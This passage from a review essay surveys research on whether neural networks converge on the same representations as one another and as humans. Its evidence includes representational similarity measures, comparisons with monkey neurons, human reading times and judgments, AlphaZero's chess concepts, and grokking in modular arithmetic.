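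Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis", that networks are converging on which items they place near each other. If the Platonic hypothesis is true, so is this one, but networks could agree on every item's neighbours and still arrange the whole set differently.

### Which items, and how far apart

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, all 1,024 items are joined by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. The score is the number of links two networks have in common. It also rose with network size, and it ranked the 204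 pairs in almost the same order as shared neighbours did.

They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. If a link has length a in one network and b in the other, after rescaling, it counts for

exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

τ sets how much mismatch the test allows. When τ is 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network counts for 39% of a perfect match, and when τ is 0.01 it counts for almost nothing. The networks kept 35–39% of their original scores when τ was 0.1 and under 6% when it was 0.01. A stricter test can only lower the scores, so it is more significant that their rise with network size also flattened.

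The spanning tree is less global than it seems because it always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle*. In their data, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two networks shared. The networks also shared more of the other links than chance would produce, but this overlap didn't clearly increase with network size.

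Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for depth can remove a real trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which need not be the layers that match best. Calibration changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but hardly changed it in the Pythia family. When they compared only middle layers, or only last layers, the calibrated CKA trend kept its direction in all four model families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

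Their results also make the local trend less certain. In the BLOOMZ family, switching to another standard way of rescaling the representations changed the correlation between model size and shared neighbours in the middle layers from 0.84 to −0.92. There is good evidence that vision and language networks share more neighbours than expected by chance, but whether they appear to share more as they grow depends partly on such technical choices.

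The Platonic hypothesis doesn't define when two representations count as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a loose definition can make convergence almost trivial on a small sample, while different networks generally can't meet one that requires identical distances.

### Cars by pose or by make

With only 1,024 items, two networks may pick the same nearest neighbour because the set contains no closer match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more images and captions. The share of the ten nearest neighbours that a vision network and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

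The researchers illustrate the reason with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both networks might match it to the only other car. In a large one, the vision network may match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same model of car. Both networks divide cars into finer groups, but each separates some cars that the other groups together.

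Ten neighbours are about 1% of the original collection but a tiny fraction of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% instead, the score stayed about the same as the collection grew. The networks therefore agree on broad categories and disagree within them. Longer captions helped, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words, and the two kinds of network remained much less alike than networks of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to Uexküll's animals, whose perceived worlds overlap only partly.

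Shi and colleagues measured how quickly two networks' agreement on the ten nearest neighbours falls as the collection grows. Each doubling of the collection cut agreement by about a third for a typical vision–language pair and by about 14% for two vision networks, but barely changed it for two copies of the same small language model trained from different random starting points. So the kind of data strongly affects the finer distinctions a network makes.

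Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models. Models that did better on reasoning and knowledge tests than those in the original study were less similar to vision networks than the trend predicted. The similarity appeared to have levelled off.

These measures compare how networks arrange items, not where they draw the boundaries between categories, so two networks could score perfectly and still have different categories. Suppose the learners with two and three bins both represent a point by its position between 0 and 1. They agree on every neighbour and every distance, so they score 1 on all these measures, but their categories cross-cut.

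### The same answers from different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that networks can give identical answers with very different representations. They study a simple network with two layers of connections, W₁ and W₂. It represents an input x as W₁x and outputs W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so the network can transform its representation by Q as long as the next layer undoes the change. A robot's network could magnify differences in colour a hundredfold and then shrink them again before acting. Its decisions would be the same, but objects of the same colour would now be much closer to each other than to anything else. In one example, the researchers arranged the representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without affecting the network's answers. The reverse is also possible, because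 a different second layer can turn the same representation into different answers.

The task alone therefore doesn't make networks converge. Braun and colleagues found that requiring a network to cope with noisy inputs or to generalise well didn't remove this freedom either, but requiring it to cope with noise in its own connections largely did. Shi and colleagues found something similar in simple linear networks that learned to reconstruct their inputs. With ordinary training, no two runs met the study's standard for similar distances or shared neighbours, however much data the networks had. When training also penalised large connection strengths, the runs reliably agreed once there was enough data. In these cases, whether networks learning about the same world converged depended on how they were trained.

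*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches a different result by defining similarity in terms of information. It counts two representations as similar if they are equally useful for reconstructing the input, and shows that they are then equally useful for every task derived from that input. This concerns what a network could do with its representation, but the network may use only part of it.

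Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for such differences in language models from eight families. They gave the models 800 problems and split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model's answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), though the reverse was true for mathematics.

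This suggests that the models take in a problem in similar ways and then process it differently. But Usama and Chang did not calibrate their scores, and networks with random connections scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the early similarity may therefore come from the networks' design. The later drop is better evidence that the models diverge, but it doesn't show which concepts they use.

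### A shared world or shared data

Networks may also agree because they learned from the same data. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) found that representations were more similar when the networks' training data or tasks overlapped, and most similar when both did. Many large models learn from overlapping collections of internet data, so their agreement is weaker evidence about how the world divides up than agreement between models trained on separate data would be.

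Using photographs for one network and text for another only partly avoids this problem. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they usually photograph a dog because it is a dog. If a vision network and a language model both group dogs together, the grouping may come from the world, from human interests, or from both. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that any capable learner would form the category "dog".

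Brain recordings allow a test on data that people don't compose in this way. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. The test recordings came from six people watching three hours of a television comedy. Brain activity is similar from one moment to the next, so ordinary shuffling would have set the chance level too low. The researchers instead shifted one recording in time against the other, which kept this continuity but broke the match between them.

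The researchers measured each network's quality by how well its representations predicted standard features of the signal, such as its strength at different frequencies. Better networks were more similar to networks from other families, whether similarity was measured by neighbours or by CKA. The number of parameters didn't consistently predict similarity. The link between quality and similarity may partly result from how quality was measured, since networks that preserve the same features of the signal have at least those features in common.

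The comparison with language models did not fit the Aristotelian hypothesis. Better EEG networks were more similar to language models by CKA but did not consistently share more neighbours with them, which is nearly the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found for images and text. With only 14 networks and six viewers, this result may not replicate. The recordings also came from human brains responding to a programme made for people, so we can't use them to separate the structure of the world from the structure of human interests.

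## Whether models stay human-like once they pass human accuracy

Networks could converge with one another while becoming less like people. If their concepts turn alien once they pass human performance, as Olah's curve suggests, models should become more human-like as they improve, then less so after they overtake us. Researchers have looked for this pattern by comparing models with people's answers, mistakes, reading times and brain activity, and with the activity of monkeys' neurons.

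### Monkey neurons and image regions

About a year after AlexNet appeared, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects respond to images much as neurons in the inferotemporal cortex do, a part of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. To measure the resemblance, researchers show the same images to a monkey and a network. They fit a formula that predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the activity in one of the network's layers, and test it on images they left out of the fitting. For some years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' activity better.

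Linsley, Feng and Serre report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that this trend has since reversed. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark, networks predicted the neurons' responses better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rose to about 70%. At that point they explained about half of the variation in the responses. Beyond 70%, more accurate networks tended to predict the responses less well.

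A similar reversal appeared in a second set of recordings, using several hundred networks from a decade of computer vision. Of these networks, 111 had accuracy within the human range, and four, all from the EVA family, exceeded it. Yet EVA-02, from 2023, predicted the neurons' activity only about as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data made better predictions. Among the more accurate ones, size, architecture, training data and other design features made no clear difference.

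To find out what the networks relied on, Linsley and colleagues used ClickMe, a game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that would help a "virtual student" recognise the object. They compared these regions with maps of the pixels that most affected a network's decision. The closest match came from a network trained to withstand adversarial examples, whose maps captured about half of the variation in the human maps. The match dropped steeply in more accurate networks, which relied more on background textures, watermarks and printed labels.

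Training networks to use the regions that people marked reverses this drift. The method, called harmonisation, adds a penalty whenever the network's map of important pixels differs from the human map. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) applied it to six networks, using human maps for 200,000 images. The harmonised networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best of 135 ordinary networks. This suggests that the drift came from the networks' training rather than their architecture. But none of the six belonged to the EVA family, so the result doesn't show that harmonisation would work in a network more accurate than people.

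### A decline or a plateau

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found no decline. They tested more than 600 networks on eight datasets, which included recordings from monkeys' neurons and three kinds of human brain recording. To describe the trend, they fitted the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where S is how well a network predicts the recordings, and X is its number of training images, its number of parameters or the computing power used to train it. A, λ and α are constants. As X grows, S approaches a ceiling, E. In all eight datasets, prediction improved and then levelled off. This formula can't describe a decline, but the researchers also compared prediction directly with accuracy at recognising objects. The more accurate networks still predicted better on average, by a margin that shrank towards the top.

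Differences between architectures also shrank. CORnet-S, a design inspired by the brain's visual system, clearly beat vision transformers when there were few training images, but with more images the transformers caught up, and some overtook it.

Fine-tuning the networks on brain recordings raised the plateau slightly. For ViT-S, a small transformer, the average prediction score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its object recognition accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The improvement in prediction score usually carried over to datasets not used for fine-tuning and grew with the number of recordings.

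The two groups may disagree partly because they tested different networks. Gokce and colleagues mainly tested networks trained on at most 1.4 million images, and added only 12 larger ones. Linsley's group tested many networks trained on far more data, including the few that were more accurate than people. But this difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because ViT-S was already well past the 70% mark.

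The formula used to predict neurons' activity from a network's could also affect the results. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues used partial least squares, which first combines a layer's signals into a smaller number. Gokce and colleagues used ridge regression, which keeps every signal but discourages large weights. Braun and colleagues showed that a network can shrink a distinction in one layer and magnify it again in the next without changing its answers. If the most accurate networks shrink the distinctions that neurons make, partial least squares is more likely than ridge regression to lose them. The amount of data used to fit the formula affected prediction more than anything else Gokce and colleagues varied.

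The benchmarks also differ. Linsley's group looked only at the inferotemporal cortex, and the recordings they added in 2023 to those from Brain-Score came from patches of it that respond strongly to faces. Gokce and colleagues averaged over many regions, from the earliest stages of vision upwards, which could hide a decline in one of them. The face-patch recordings were also unusual because each monkey saw only 14 images but looked at many different points in each, which let the researchers map which parts of an image excited a neuron. A network that relies on the background would do badly on this test, even if it could predict which whole photographs excite the neuron.

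However, both groups had one set of recordings in common, taken while monkeys viewed thousands of images of objects. Brain-Score showed a decline on this set and Gokce and colleagues found a plateau, so the choice of recordings can't be the only cause of the difference. Scoring the EVA networks on the inferotemporal cortex alone, with both formulas, would show how much of the decline comes from the method.

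### Mistakes on silhouettes

Two people who recognise the same number of objects may fail on different ones, so comparing their mistakes can reveal differences that accuracy doesn't. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared the mistakes of 45 models with those of people. Each model had to identify 80 black silhouettes, choosing each time from 16 options such as "bear" or "bicycle". Ten people had done the same task in an earlier study and averaged 71.9% accuracy. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than that.

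Counting how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong would mostly measure their accuracy. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will match on 90.5% of items even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. The researchers therefore corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of zero means the model's mistakes are unrelated to people's. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Only four of the 34 models reached this level: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4-Pro (0.493). The median κ for the other 30 was 78% of the human average.

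Across all 45 models, human-likeness had a weak positive correlation with accuracy (0.38), although the study's title suggests that it falls as accuracy rises. Human-likeness did not rise or fall steadily across newer versions of a model. Claude Opus, for example, scored 0.431 in version 4.5, 0.589 in version 4.6 and 0.329 in version 4.7. These scores are rough because the test used only 80 silhouettes, and for most of the 34 models, the margin of error on accuracy includes the human average.

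The study also included 15 image encoders, networks that only turn an image into a representation. Their human-likeness varied with their training task. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, had the highest κ of the encoders (0.453) and was best at choosing the odd one out of three objects. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, was best at choosing the odd one out of three colours. BEiT and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images, had the lowest κ on silhouettes (0.172 and 0.188).

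These differences come from only a few encoders of each type, and encoders with similar training could differ widely. Like CLIP, SigLIP learned from captions, and it was more accurate than CLIP, but its κ was only 0.365. The models' rankings also agreed only weakly across tasks, so a model that groups colours as people do may not group objects as they do.

People can separate only about 6 to 12 groups of points by colour in a chart. In one task, Athreya and Malladi tested whether the models share this limit by asking them to count the colours in similar charts. Accuracy didn't change in that range for any type of model as it does for people. This fits Griffiths's argument that some human traits come from limits that machines don't share, although many of the models were poor at counting colours.

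### Words that models predict too well

In language, the best evidence for a reversal comes from how long people look at words. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

If a model gives a word a probability of one in eight, the word's surprisal is 3 bits. People take longer to read surprising words, so a model whose probabilities match human expectations should help predict reading times. In early studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better.

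Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared models from three families of transformers, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. In each family, every increase in size made the fit to people's reading times worse. The larger models underestimated how long people spend on nouns and adjectives, and especially on names.

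In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) attribute most of this to rare words. They divided the words in four collections of reading times into five groups by frequency. The larger models' disadvantage was greatest for the rarest fifth, because they predicted words that surprised human readers. When given less of the preceding text, the larger models lost more of their ability to predict rare words, so part of their advantage on those words came from using earlier text.

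Oh and colleagues also followed the Pythia models through training. The fit to reading times improved for about the first two billion tokens, as the models began to learn rare words. Further training, which continued to about 300 billion tokens, made the fit worse, and more so for the larger models. By Griffiths's calculation for GPT-3, two billion tokens would take a person roughly 25 years of nonstop talking, so the fit began to worsen at about the point where the models had seen more language than a person is likely to encounter in a lifetime.

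Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer another explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. An n-gram model predicts each word from the previous n − 1 words by counting how often each sequence occurs. They found that reading times correlated best with a word's overall frequency and with predictions from the single word before it. The correlation was weaker when predictions used more of the preceding words. The Pythia models' predictions were closest to those based on these simple counts after about two billion tokens of training, which is also when they fitted reading times best.

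They suggest that readers' eyes move too quickly for more sophisticated prediction. People usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs more than 100 milliseconds of that to prepare the next eye movement, so it often has to decide to move on before it has fully combined the previous words into a meaning. If so, reading times mostly reflect quick, shallow prediction, and a model could fit them poorly while understanding the text much as the reader eventually does.

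A similar trend appears in brain scans, which don't depend on eye movements. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) used surprisal from 17 models to predict activity in the brain's language areas. They used one dataset from 78 people listening to stories and another from a few people reading short passages. Larger models predicted activity less accurately in both, though the trend in the second was no longer statistically significant when the researchers averaged the readers' responses.

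The reversal is less consistent in Chinese. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models, ranging from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese. Larger models better predicted reading times for a detective novel, and the benefit of adding surprisal when predicting total reading time more than doubled between the smallest model and the largest. The fit to total reading time peaked in the middle of the size range for news reports and fell sharply in the two largest models for encyclopedia-style passages.

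The type of text can't fully explain the reversal. News and encyclopedias contain many names and facts, which a large model may know better than the reader, but Oh and colleagues also found the reversal in English readers of an Agatha Christie novel. Resemblance to n-grams helped explain the results for the news and encyclopedia texts but not for the Chinese novel. Zhu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about model size from a single collection of texts.

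### Larger batteries of experiments

Reading times capture only a small part of how people think. CogGym, a collection of 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers, covers much more, including judgments about causes, other people's beliefs, moral blame and how objects will move. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave these experiments to 50 models and compared the models' average answers with people's. They scored the match with R², the share of the variation in one set of answers that the other can account for.

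Larger models were more human-like. Among models with published weights, the correlation between R² and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.81 for text experiments. The best scores were 0.59 for text, 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video, while comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave scores above 0.9. To check whether faulty copies of the experiments caused this gap, the researchers repeated 15 experiments with 521 new people. The new participants' answers matched the original participants' answers much better (0.84) than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (0.62).

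Wu and colleagues also asked whether models differed from people because the models were better at the tasks. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy, and in these Gemini averaged 73% and people 79%. The better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers matched theirs. The researchers therefore see no evidence that superhuman models are less human-like. But this is a weak test of whether models become less human-like after the peak, because Gemini was on average no better than people, and its results can't show what happens well beyond human accuracy.

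Children offer another comparison because their abilities vary so much with age. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six kinds of task, including maths, vocabulary and working out what a character in a story believes. More capable models were more similar to children in which tasks were hard for them and, to a smaller extent, in which questions within a task were hard.

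But the larger models' mistakes in maths, sentence understanding and reasoning about beliefs resembled those of more able children, while the smallest models' mistakes resembled those of less able children, who were often younger. A study of only young children might therefore have concluded that models become less human-like as they get larger, when they had only come to resemble older children. In one of the maths comparisons, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly, so there was no pattern of difficulty to compare with the children's.

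### Knowing more or dividing differently

A model can depart from human behaviour without having different concepts. If a sentence begins "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a model may predict "Ouagadougou" when many readers wouldn't. The model has learned a fact that those readers haven't, but its concept of a capital may be the same as theirs. Such differences in factual knowledge could explain most of the reversal in reading times, because the reversal is concentrated in rare words.

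Studies of models' internal representations support this reading. Lin and Schuler note that when other researchers predicted brain activity from these representations instead of from surprisal, larger models did better than smaller ones. A model's predictions can thus become less human while its representations keep or gain the information needed to predict human brain activity. The contrast isn't conclusive, because larger models usually represent each word with more numbers, which gives researchers more to fit to the brain data.

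The silhouette scores mix the two kinds of difference. A model's κ falls when it recognises silhouettes that most people get wrong, and also when it fails on ones that most people get right. Only the second suggests that the model relies on unfamiliar cues, because knowing more wouldn't make it fail on easy silhouettes. The children's tasks provide a clearer example. Children found it easier to mentally rotate flat shapes than solid ones, while the models did better with solid ones, although their overall performance was close to guessing. Greater knowledge doesn't explain this reversal.

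Questions without a correct answer avoid the problem. When Athreya and Malladi showed models three objects and asked for the odd one out, the best model, GPT-5.5, made the usual human choice 56% of the time. Always choosing the same position would have matched that choice 39% of the time, and people repeating the test matched it 86% of the time. Knowing more facts about the objects would not have closed this gap. Many CogGym questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, also have no correct answer. Across CogGym as a whole, the models' answers are still far from people's, but larger models come closer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models became less human-like after passing human ability.

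The image regions in ClickMe are the best evidence that models do not stay human-like. A network that recognises an object partly by a watermark gives the same label as a person, but for a different reason, as long as the object and watermark appear together. Its labels would differ from ours if someone removed the watermark or put it on a picture of something else. The networks with the highest accuracy on ImageNet may therefore draw different category boundaries from people, and tests on similar photographs would not reveal the difference.

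## What networks learn when they have no human examples

Networks trained on labelled photographs or written text get some of their categories from people. Even the protein and retina models learned from data or labels that people had chosen. AlphaZero is a cleaner test of whether a network forms human concepts on its own, because it learned chess only from the rules and games against itself. It became stronger than any human player, and if it formed the concepts that chess players use, it didn't copy them from people.

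AlphaZero is an imperfect test because it still relies on some human ideas. People invented chess. The network also receives each position as a stack of 8 × 8 grids, with separate grids for each player's pawns, knights and so on, so it doesn't have to discover that there are different kinds of piece.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, like its successor MuZero, combines a network with a search. Training adjusts the network to predict the results of the games and the moves that the search preferred.

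McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed the network through a million training steps. They used probes, which are simple formulas that try to calculate a human concept from a network's internal activity. For most concepts, the probe was

concept ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where the z's are the 16,384 activity values in one layer, and the researchers chose the weights w and the constant b to fit example positions. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so that the probe couldn't learn much chess of its own. The score, r², is 1 for perfect prediction.

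Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose designers wrote ideas such as king safety into its scoring formula. The researchers added 116 of their own, including forks, pins and whether a player still has both bishops. They tested each concept at every layer and at many points in training, and compared the results with those from probes given only the raw board.

Many concepts became easier to predict around step 32,000. The probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score before step 16,000, but r² exceeded 0.75 in the later layers by step 64,000. The network also represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so it was computing at least one move ahead even without the search. A second training run gave similar results.

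To find out which concepts mattered most, McGrath and colleagues used them to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Material, the total worth of a player's pieces, became important at about training step 16,000. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about step 32,000. By step 128,000, AlphaZero's relative piece values were close to those beginners learn from books. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, looked at games between successive versions before seeing these measurements. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it understood material, and that later versions had mainly improved at king safety.

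AlphaZero discovered standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, but it reached them by a different route than humans did. Nearly all the earliest recorded games begin by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players tried more alternatives over the centuries. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves equal weight and then narrowed them down. Separate training runs also differed in how they answered the Ruy Lopez opening. Two of four runs strongly preferred the Berlin defence, and the other two preferred a traditional pawn move. The researchers see no major theoretical difference between these replies, so learners could share the same concepts and still choose differently.

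As with Evo 2's prophage feature, a probe with a high score might be detecting something that only accompanies the human concept, or information that the network doesn't use. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Many of the low-scoring concepts involved pawns, but there are usually many pawns on the board, and the penalty on a probe's weights makes it hard to represent them all.

Some concepts were easy to predict from AlphaZero's early layers but much harder to predict from later ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) reports a similar drop in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy for concepts such as control of the centre fell from as much as 85% in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones. The paper calls this a drift towards "alien representations". McGrath and colleagues give a milder explanation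 for the drop in AlphaZero, suggesting that the network may use a concept in an intermediate step and then discard it or store it in a more complicated form.

Any chess player could understand the cause of one set of the probe's errors. In the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated White's prospects compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search handles such exchanges, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for them, but AlphaZero's network does.

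A more basic limit of these probes is that they can find only concepts people already have. The researchers also tested them on positions from human games, where concepts AlphaZero uses in its own games may rarely apply.

### Four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, started from the network instead. AlphaZero's search compares a preferred line of play with worse alternatives. The researchers looked for a concept vector, a list of weights on the network's activity values that scores positions on the preferred line higher than those on a rejected one. They required the vector to use as few activity values as possible.

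A vector found this way might reflect only quirks of the positions used to find it, so the researchers tested whether another network could learn from it. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on the full version's moves in positions where the vector's score was high, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

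To test for novelty, the researchers compared the network's activity on positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a vector if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the main patterns of activity on AlphaZero's games than from those on human games. "New" here means unusual in recorded human play, so some player may still have had the idea.

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles by choosing positions that illustrated them well. Four top grandmasters attempted some puzzles unaided, then studied others along with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted a fresh set. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the solutions, though some improved much more than others.

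This is the best evidence so far that people can learn concepts from a superhuman system's internals. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without the concepts. The players may have learned partly to expect AlphaZero's style of move. They also learned from examples rather than definitions, so a player could find the right move without having the same concept as the network.

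Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp. Their method keeps only what can be taught, so it could hardly have shown otherwise. The 97.6% it discarded may be mostly noise, but would also include any concept too complicated to teach from a set of examples. The student was another version of AlphaZero, so the filter may also have kept concepts that suit such networks and rejected some that people could have learned.

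### Adding on a circle

Researchers can examine much smaller networks more completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 is 2. They used a clock with 113 hours and trained the network on the answers to 30% of the possible sums.

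The network soon memorised the answers it was trained on but got most other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly began to get nearly all of them right, a delayed improvement known as grokking. This didn't happen when the researchers removed the penalty on large connection strengths.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. On the seven-hour clock, each hour is a turn of about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is a turn of 257.1 degrees and 4 is a turn of 205.7. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

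cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Here this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22. The matching rule for sines gives 0.97. Together they identify an angle of 102.9 degrees, which is two hours. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this result. It repeats the calculation at several "frequencies", at which each hour is a larger turn, and adds up the scores. With two frequencies, the scores for 5 + 4 are:

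| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.4 degrees per hour | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 102.9 degrees per hour | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The larger lead matters more on a clock with 113 hours, where a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies. Removing those five reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

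Nobody had taught the network trigonometry, and hardly anyone would add whole numbers this way. The method is surprising but not alien, because every step uses mathematics that people have known for centuries.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks don't learn Nanda's method, which they called the Clock. They described another method, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle. On the seven-hour clock, 5 + 4, 6 + 3, 2 + 0 and 1 + 1 all equal 2, and the averages for these sums lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer from the line, without multiplying cosines and sines.

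In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found that Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same. This weakens one reason to doubt convergence on harder tasks, which is that networks seemed to settle on unrelated methods even for a simple one. The researchers trained hundreds of networks on a 59-hour clock and studied all the neurons that shared a frequency as a group. In both designs, the first-layer activity of such a group formed a filled disc, the shape expected of the Pizza. A downloaded copy of an original Clock network showed the same disc. They conclude that the pure Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

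Networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions. Flattening this surface in the right way gives the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the doughnut and the disc as versions of one solution, but someone who compared only the first layers could reasonably call them different.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that the networks share at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave only one. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers.

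The waves are common but not inevitable. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that they appeared in every training run from a random start, with each neuron settling on a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a network with only one neuron does not always settle on one.

Multiplication on the clock seemed much messier, because earlier studies had found that networks trained on it used every frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the mess came from listing the numbers in the usual order. On the seven-hour clock, leaving out 0, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before repeating. Number these positions from 0 to 5, and 6 is in position 3 while 4 is in position 4. Adding the positions gives 7, which wraps round to position 1, which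 holds 3. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 6 × 4 is 24, or three more than 21.

Nguyen put the numbers in this order for a 113-hour clock and found that the network used only four main frequencies. Of its 512 neurons, 496 each responded mainly to one frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The network had converted multiplication into addition and then used the circle. Mathematicians already knew this ordering, but earlier researchers hadn't used it to look for frequencies. Nguyen found the mechanism in about 80% of training runs.

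### Mine and yours

Researchers also had to change their categories to understand a network trained on Othello. In this board game, players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line. The network saw only lists of moves and learned to predict which could come next.

Researchers first used probes to look for which squares held black discs and which held white ones. Simple probes did badly but more complicated ones succeeded, so the network seemed to store the board in a tangled form. In 2023, Nanda and two other researchers instead tested simple probes for which discs belonged to the player about to move, and these worked well.

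Suppose we write black as +1 and white as −1, and do the same for the player to move. Then

"mine" or "yours" = colour of the disc × colour of the player to move

with +1 meaning "mine". A simple probe can only add up weighted values, so it can't undo this multiplication to recover the colour. But the network's scheme suits its task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when we state it in terms of "mine" and "yours". As with "heavy" and "matched" for the robot's objects, either scheme can be worked out from the other, here by anyone who knows whose turn it is.

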